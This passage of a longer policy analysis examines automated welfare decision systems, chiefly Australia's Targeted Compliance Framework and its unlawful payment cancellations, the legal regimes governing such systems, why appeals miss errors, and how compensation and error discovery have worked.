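How cautiously an agency should start depends on how its mistakes would affect people. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. In the example of the new benefit, 400,000 eligible people do not claim an average of £1,000 a year. If letters raised take-up from 60% to 62%, another 20,000 people would receive the money, and each month of delay would cost them about £1.7 million in total. A false positive would send someone a letter about a benefit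 they couldn't have. An agency could reasonably send these letters nationwide after a short pilot, but it should move much more slowly if the same model decided whose payments to stop.

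## Legal duties, appeals and the correction of errors

Few laws require an agency to launch a system in stages, cap the number of cases or set stopping rules in advance. Laws on automated decisions mostly give people a right to information and to a review of their case. They seldom require an agency to tell anyone how uncertain a result is.

### What the law requires

| Rules | Must anyone measure errors? | Who learns about the system? | Main gaps | What follows a breach? |
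|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, developers must test accuracy | Mainly the agencies that use it | Software that only applies rules people wrote | Fines, but each country decides whether public bodies pay them |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | No explicit duty | People can ask about the logic behind a decision | Decisions with real human involvement | Fines, with the same exception, and compensation |
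| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No explicit duty | The agency must tell the person about the decision | Decisions with meaningful human involvement | Action by the data regulator, and compensation |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Yes, departments must test for bias and monitor results | The public, through an impact assessment | Provinces and national security systems | Internal government measures |
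| US memo on high-impact AI | Yes, agencies must test before use and monitor afterwards | The public, through a list of uses | States, national security systems and uses with a waiver | The agency must stop using the system |
| Australia's privacy reforms | No | Readers of privacy policies, from 10 December 2026 | Intelligence agencies | Action by the privacy regulator |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating uncertainty. Its high-risk category includes AI that public bodies use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Developers have to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured this. An agency must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it puts people's rights at risk. But the accuracy figure describes the whole system, and the Act doesn't require a range around an individual score. A claimant can ask what part the system played in the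 decision about her, but not how often the system is wrong. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in benefits.

The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules people wrote, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging or the Targeted Compliance Framework. Canada's directive does cover such software, so a Canadian department would have had to answer a questionnaire about the system's likely effects and publish the result. If the system fell into the top two of the four impact levels, a person would have had to make the final decision.

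The GDPR and the UK law apply their main safeguards only when software decides alone. The GDPR bans such decisions, with exceptions for those that a country's law authorises. The UK now allows most of them if the agency tells people, lets them respond and offers a human review. HMRC says its staff, not software, suspended child benefit, so these safeguards may not have applied to the 14,000 eligible families who lost money. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the GDPR's reach by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A claimant using that ruling against a benefits agency would have to show that its staff relied heavily on a score, but she can't see from outside how much they did.

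The American memo, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, has the most direct remedy. It gave federal agencies a year to test their high-impact AI, assess its effects and offer people a way to appeal. An agency must stop using any system that doesn't meet these requirements, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. But people harmed by a breach can't sue under the memo, and it doesn't bind the states, which run much of the American welfare system.

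### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australian law lets a department's computer make social security decisions and treats them as decisions of its secretary, the department's most senior official. In April 2022 parliament changed "must" to "may" in the law on cancelling job seekers' payments, because cancellation is sometimes the wrong response. Someone who breaks the rule by missing a morning appointment, for example, may not deserve to lose four weeks' income if they turn up that afternoon. The framework's software kept cancelling payments automatically after the change.

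Officials had a chance to catch the problem a year earlier. In April 2021 Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, asked the employment department (DEWR) what removing "must" would mean and said it was "critically important" to discuss the change. DEWR answered that it didn't intend to change any processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, DEWR's policy team thought the department's lawyers knew that a computer made the cancellations. The lawyers had never designed the new wording to support automation, and they thought the policy team understood what it meant.

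Both agencies had quality checks, but neither checked the software against the law. DEWR tested the software against its own business rules, which still reflected the old law. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions that the law didn't support, but they too believed that automatic cancellation was legal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to start their tests from the legislation and to repeat them whenever they modify a system. Agencies should also repeat the tests when the law changes, because in this case nobody had modified the system.

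The same 2022 Act required DEWR's secretary to set out a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on natural justice, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility, but it set no deadline. DEWR drafted the framework in 2022 and 2023, then put it aside to wait for government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have adopted a framework and revised it later, which is surely right. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in late October.

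The framework might not have prevented the error. DEWR told the Ombudsman that the draft mostly wrote existing protections into law, and the existing checks had missed the problem. A framework would have helped only if it had added a new kind of check, such as having a lawyer compare each automated step with the statute.

The correction was slow at every stage.

| Date | Event | Months since the law changed |
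|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers, advising on something else, raise the problem | 17 |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice | 23 |
| July 2024 | DEWR pauses the cancellations | 27 |
| November 2024 | DEWR tells the Ombudsman | 31 |
| February 2025 | DEWR's secretary publicly announces the pause | 34 |
| June 2025 | DEWR begins contacting the people affected | 38 |

DEWR took almost six weeks just to make a formal request for advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused the cancellations in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. A rough calculation suggests it should have. The system cancelled about 36 payments a month, and DEWR later recommended compensation averaging about A$1,440. If the cancellations had turned out to be lawful, pausing them would have cost the government about A$52,000 a month. Some job seekers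 might also have taken their obligations less seriously, but DEWR could have kept its milder penalties during the pause.

DEWR fixed two coding errors that had kept people in the penalty zone for too long, but in February 2024 it found that the fixes had created a third error, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. After the July 2024 pause, the system mistakenly cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different rule. In February 2025 Services Australia was still sending letters warning that the next failure might lead to cancellation, although DEWR had stopped those cancellations seven months earlier.

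Many of the unlawful decisions affected people who already had difficulties. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 cancellations affecting 964 people. Some coverage gives the number of people as 9,642 because it mistakenly includes the footnote number 2. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

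### Why appeals miss errors

An appeal can correct an error only if the person affected learns of the decision, suspects that it is wrong, finds out how to challenge it, proves her point and persists until someone rules on the case. If 70% of the wrongly treated people who reach each of these five steps complete it, only 17% of the errors are corrected. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that an agency's decisions are sound, though the agency may read it that way.

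In the Australian case, even well-informed people had little reason to suspect an error. A job seeker with no excuse for missing an appointment would have assumed that she had no case, even though her cancellation was unlawful, and nothing in her letter indicated otherwise. Services Australia's template gave no detailed reasons for the cancellation and mentioned the right to a review in small print. It included a statement that it was a notice of a decision under social security law, but didn't explain that the person could therefore go to a tribunal. Officials are supposed to explain appeal rights by phone as well, but in one of the four recorded investigations the Ombudsman viewed, the official didn't.

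Job seekers can't appeal against some of the decisions that matter most. Providers, which are private companies under contract to DEWR, record a demerit when a job seeker fails to meet a requirement without a good reason. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether she can meet the requirements, and if it decides she can, she enters the penalty zone. She can't have the demerits or the assessment formally reviewed. She can complain about her provider to DEWR, but if she complains to Services Australia by mistake, it sends a standard letter advising her only that she may wish to contact the relevant organisation.

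People can also struggle to prove their case. Between July and September 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 people and found that 51% were not capable of meeting the requirements their providers had set. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was information that the person had only just disclosed. Some may have told their provider earlier without the provider recording it. The Ombudsman observed that the result depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves and how willing they were to share personal details with a stranger. An illness or language barrier that causes someone to miss an appointment can therefore also prevent them from showing that they had a good reason.

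Many people can't afford to wait for a ruling. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a man who claimed income support in June 2025. Services Australia granted the claim on 21 July and cancelled it two days later because he had not agreed to a job plan in time. The tribunal decided his case on 16 July 2026, almost a year after the cancellation. Someone with no savings would probably have made a new claim or borrowed money long before then.

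Appeal figures reveal little about how many decisions are wrong. States pay private insurers to run much of Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. In 2023 the health department's inspector general reported that the insurers it studied had denied one in eight requests for advance approval of treatment in 2019. Patients appealed against about 11% of the denials, and insurers reversed 36% of the appealed denials. These figures include decisions by people as well as software. If a reversal means an error, at least 4% of all the denials were wrong. If every unchallenged denial was also wrong, the figure would be 93%. Neither extreme is likely, but the appeal figures can't narrow the range.

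A high reversal rate may also mean either that an agency makes many mistakes or that only people with strong cases appeal. An agency can find out which by reviewing decisions nobody has challenged. Michigan did this with its fraud findings and reversed about 70% of the unchallenged ones, so the lack of an appeal did not mean the agency had been right.

Services Australia also has evidence that doesn't depend on appeals, because it investigates each alleged failure by someone in the penalty zone before imposing a penalty. Between April 2022 and July 2024, it investigated 18,170 alleged failures and rejected 27% of them after speaking to the job seeker. In 21% of the rejections, a medical condition had prevented the person from complying. In another 21%, the person had been confused, for example by turning up at the wrong time or place. This confusion suggests that appointment notices should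 be clearer, a remedy that no individual appeal would produce. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that DEWR use such data to find providers whose decisions are often wrong, and that it tell providers when their decisions are overturned.

### Finding everyone affected

A successful appeal normally corrects one case. To correct an error in a rule or a program, the agency has to find everyone affected, stop further harm, reverse the decisions without waiting for people to claim, and pay what it owes.

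The 964 people were relatively easy to find because their cancellations all came from one provision. A much larger group lost payments under another rule. When someone misses a requirement, the software can suspend their payment and set a reconnection requirement, a task they must complete to restore it. If they don't complete it within four weeks, the payment ends. The software counted the four weeks from the notice of the original failure instead of the notice about reconnecting, which in effect gave people two days too few. In September 2024, DEWR identified the fault and paused these cancellations. According to DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, people can claim for such cancellations dating back as far as December 2020.

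Estimates of the number of people affected vary widely. Economic Justice Australia, an association of community legal centres, estimated that about 310,000 people had unlawful cancellations between 2020 and 2024 (The Point, 2026). On that estimate, the 964 people in the Ombudsman's investigation were 0.3% of those affected. According to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026), the government has invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation.

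These figures can all be roughly right, because an unlawful cancellation doesn't always cost someone money. A person who had started a full-time job and stopped answering letters lost nothing when her payment ended two days early, but someone who would have phoned on the last day lost her income and had to make a new claim. The records don't show who would have phoned, so DEWR looks at whether people had found a job, earned too much to qualify or moved to another benefit. This is a sensible way to decide whom to contact first, but it would be a poor way to reject claims, since someone may have taken a bad job because her payment had stopped.

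### Paying people back

DEWR reviewed the original 964 cases without waiting for claims. Its reviewers recommended compensation only if an official who had properly considered the person's circumstances would not have cancelled the payment. By 1 December 2025 they had recommended a total of A$936,125 for 651 people, and 604 of them had received their money.

DEWR argued that the government's compensation scheme requires evidence of an actual loss in each case. This is fair in principle, because compensation should put people in the position they would have been in without the error. But DEWR was guessing, up to three years later, how an official would have used a discretion that nobody had used, and it was judging the consequences of its own mistake. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the approach unfair. People who disagreed had to find old records, and anyone who had also borrowed money or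 paid late fees had to make a separate claim. DEWR's first letter didn't tell people when the cancellation had happened, and its final letter to those who qualified didn't say how much they would receive.

It may not have saved much money either. Paying the other 313 people the same average amount would have cost about A$450,000, or A$467 for each of the 964 cases reviewed. If a review cost more than A$467 in staff time, DEWR would have spent less by paying everyone at once. It could still have invited people with larger losses to ask for more.

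The larger scheme has simpler rules. In its *Principles of compensation*, DEWR acknowledges that it was at fault and promises to invite people to apply when their eligibility is in doubt. Applicants can claim all their losses together. A written statement is usually enough to claim the missing benefit and up to A$250 of other financial losses. DEWR aims to assess each application within 90 days. It will pay for personal injury, including psychiatric injury, but not for stress or humiliation alone. The Ombudsman had wanted it to consider stress.

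DEWR paid most of the 964 people on the basis of its own review, but under the new scheme it will pay the larger group only if they apply. It sends the invitations by email, years after some of the cancellations. If 40% of 50,000 people applied, the other 30,000 would get nothing. The obstacles that stop people from appealing would then also stop them from collecting compensation. DEWR could reduce this problem by automatically paying a basic amount to anyone its own records show remained eligible and had no other income.

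### Restarting the system

DEWR resumed the reconnection cancellations on 26 October 2026, along with suspensions for people who refuse suitable work. It expects to resume the remaining penalties in early 2027. DEWR's secretary, Duggan, explains in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that those penalties must wait until people take part in key decisions and the necessary safeguards are in place. Shepparton News reported that Duggan told a Senate committee in June that the repair needed this long because it was complex.

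Deloitte's review of the framework's software suggests why adding people to the process is a large change. According to InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier*, the other countries Deloitte examined chose which cases to pursue based on risk and relied much more on staff. Any automation they had was mostly for analysis, not enforcement. Australia, by contrast, applied demerits to everyone and imposed penalties with almost no individual discretion.

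The first stage of what DEWR calls a staged restart is substantial. Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) reports that the reconnection rules led to more than 80,000 cancellations in a single year before the pause, while the persistent-failure cancellations that the Ombudsman investigated affected about 36 people a month. The welfare groups behind that statement belong to DEWR's advisory group. They doubt that DEWR and Services Australia can handle the extra phone calls, and say DEWR has left important questions unanswered. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) cites the Antipoverty Centre's estimate that about a million people have to meet these requirements.

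DEWR may well have fixed the two-day fault, since changing the date a program counts from is simple. But the secretary alone decides whether the system is ready, and he restarted it before adopting the protections parliament required in 2022. A cap on weekly cancellations, with a phone call before each one, would have limited the harm from any fault DEWR has not yet found.

### Income apportionment

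Some errors are too old and too widespread for anyone to correct case by case. For years, Australian officials used a method called *income apportionment* when a payslip covered parts of two benefit fortnights. They often couldn't tell from the payslip which days the person had worked, so they spread the pay evenly over the period the payslip covered. Robodebt made a similar assumption about a whole year's income.

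Suppose a payslip covers two weeks that fall in different benefit fortnights, and the person did all the work in the first week. As in the Robodebt example, the full payment is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200.

| | Pay of A$700 | Pay of A$2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct benefit, first fortnight | A$350 | A$0 |
| Correct benefit, second fortnight | A$600 | A$600 |
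| Correct total | A$950 | A$600 |
| Total under apportionment | A$1,050 | A$400 |
| Effect of the error | A$100 too much | A$200 too little |

The same method can help one person and harm another, so officials can't correct the debts by reducing them all by a fixed percentage. They also can't recalculate the debts without knowing which days people worked, perhaps 20 years ago, for employers that may no longer exist. Even with perfect records, recalculating a million debts would take about 1,200 full-time staff a year if each debt took two hours.

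In July 2025 the Federal Court ruled that the method was invalid and confirmed that the process Australia has used since 2020 is lawful. The Nightly's *Millions of Australians to receive compensation over unlawful Centrelink debt calculation* reports that the government will waive the debts calculated this way between 2003 and 2020 and pay compensation of up to A$600. The government is also raising to A$250 the threshold below which it ignores accidental debts, which it expects to remove or prevent about 1.2 million debts in 2025–26.

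A waiver with a capped payment will be wrong in most cases. Some people will be compensated for an error that benefited them, and others will receive less than they lost. The Nightly describes the scheme as being for people who had debts, so it may also miss those who had no debt but whose benefit was too low. But calculating each amount accurately would be unreasonably expensive and would leave people waiting for years. The government made the error and can better bear the cost of the remaining inaccuracy than people on low incomes can. The higher threshold is arguably the most useful part, because it prevents small errors from becoming debts in future, whatever their cause.

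### Who finds the errors

Errors in published documents tend to come to light much sooner than errors in the handling of private cases.

| Error | Began | Discovery or ruling | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income apportionment | By 2003 | Federal Court ruling, July 2025 | About 22 years |
| Swapped formulas in the Dutch probation service's software | 2018 | Inspectorate's report, 2026 | About 8 years |
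| Australian reconnection cancellations | December 2020 | DEWR, September 2024 | Nearly 4 years |
| Australian cancellations without discretion | April 2022 | Outside lawyers, September 2023 | 17 months |
| Invented sources in Deloitte's report | July 2025 | An academic and a journalist, August 2025 | 7 weeks |
| Citations in US teenage pregnancy grant conditions | June 2026 | Grant recipients in court, 2026 | Less than 6 months |

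The last two errors were in documents that any reader could check. In the other four cases, each person saw only her own result, and nobody outside could compare it with the law or with other people's results. The table covers only six cases and can't include undiscovered errors, so the typical delay may be longer.

Public registers of algorithms could make private errors more visible, but they usually describe a system as the agency understands it. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check listed its bias analysis as an advantage, and DWP's record of the Advances model omits how many requests the model scores. An entry for the Targeted Compliance Framework in 2022 would probably have stated that an official considers each person's excuse before a cancellation, which was true but would not have exposed the missing step. A register would be more useful if it listed how many decisions a system makes,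 how many of them staff or tribunals reverse, and when a lawyer last compared the software with the law.

Auditors and inspectors can investigate without waiting for a complaint, and they can demand internal records. These powers allowed the Dutch inspectorate to examine the probation software and the National Audit Office to reconstruct the changes to HMRC's child benefit check. But they have limited staff and often begin work after the harm has occurred. HMRC had already paused its enquiries when the National Audit Office published its account.

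An ombudsman can investigate a whole system and explain in detail how it failed, as the Australian reports do. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman can't force an agency to follow his recommendations. DEWR accepted all seven recommendations in the August 2025 report, including the one to adopt the Digital Protections Framework, but more than a year later the framework was still a draft.

Courts can force an agency to act, and an American judge blocked the new grant conditions while the case was under way. But someone has to sue, and the grant recipients had large sums at stake and lawyers to represent them. A job seeker who has lost A$1,440 has little reason to spend years in court, even if thousands of others have lost the same amount. Class actions and funding for legal centres help because they let many people with small losses join in one case.

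The agency usually learns about an error first, and outsiders depend on it for an honest account. On 28 November 2024, DEWR disclosed the unlawful cancellations in a note to its quarterly statistics. The department wrote that it had learned in July 2024 that cancellations might be wrong and had "immediately stopped" them. Its lawyers had raised the problem ten months earlier, in September 2023.
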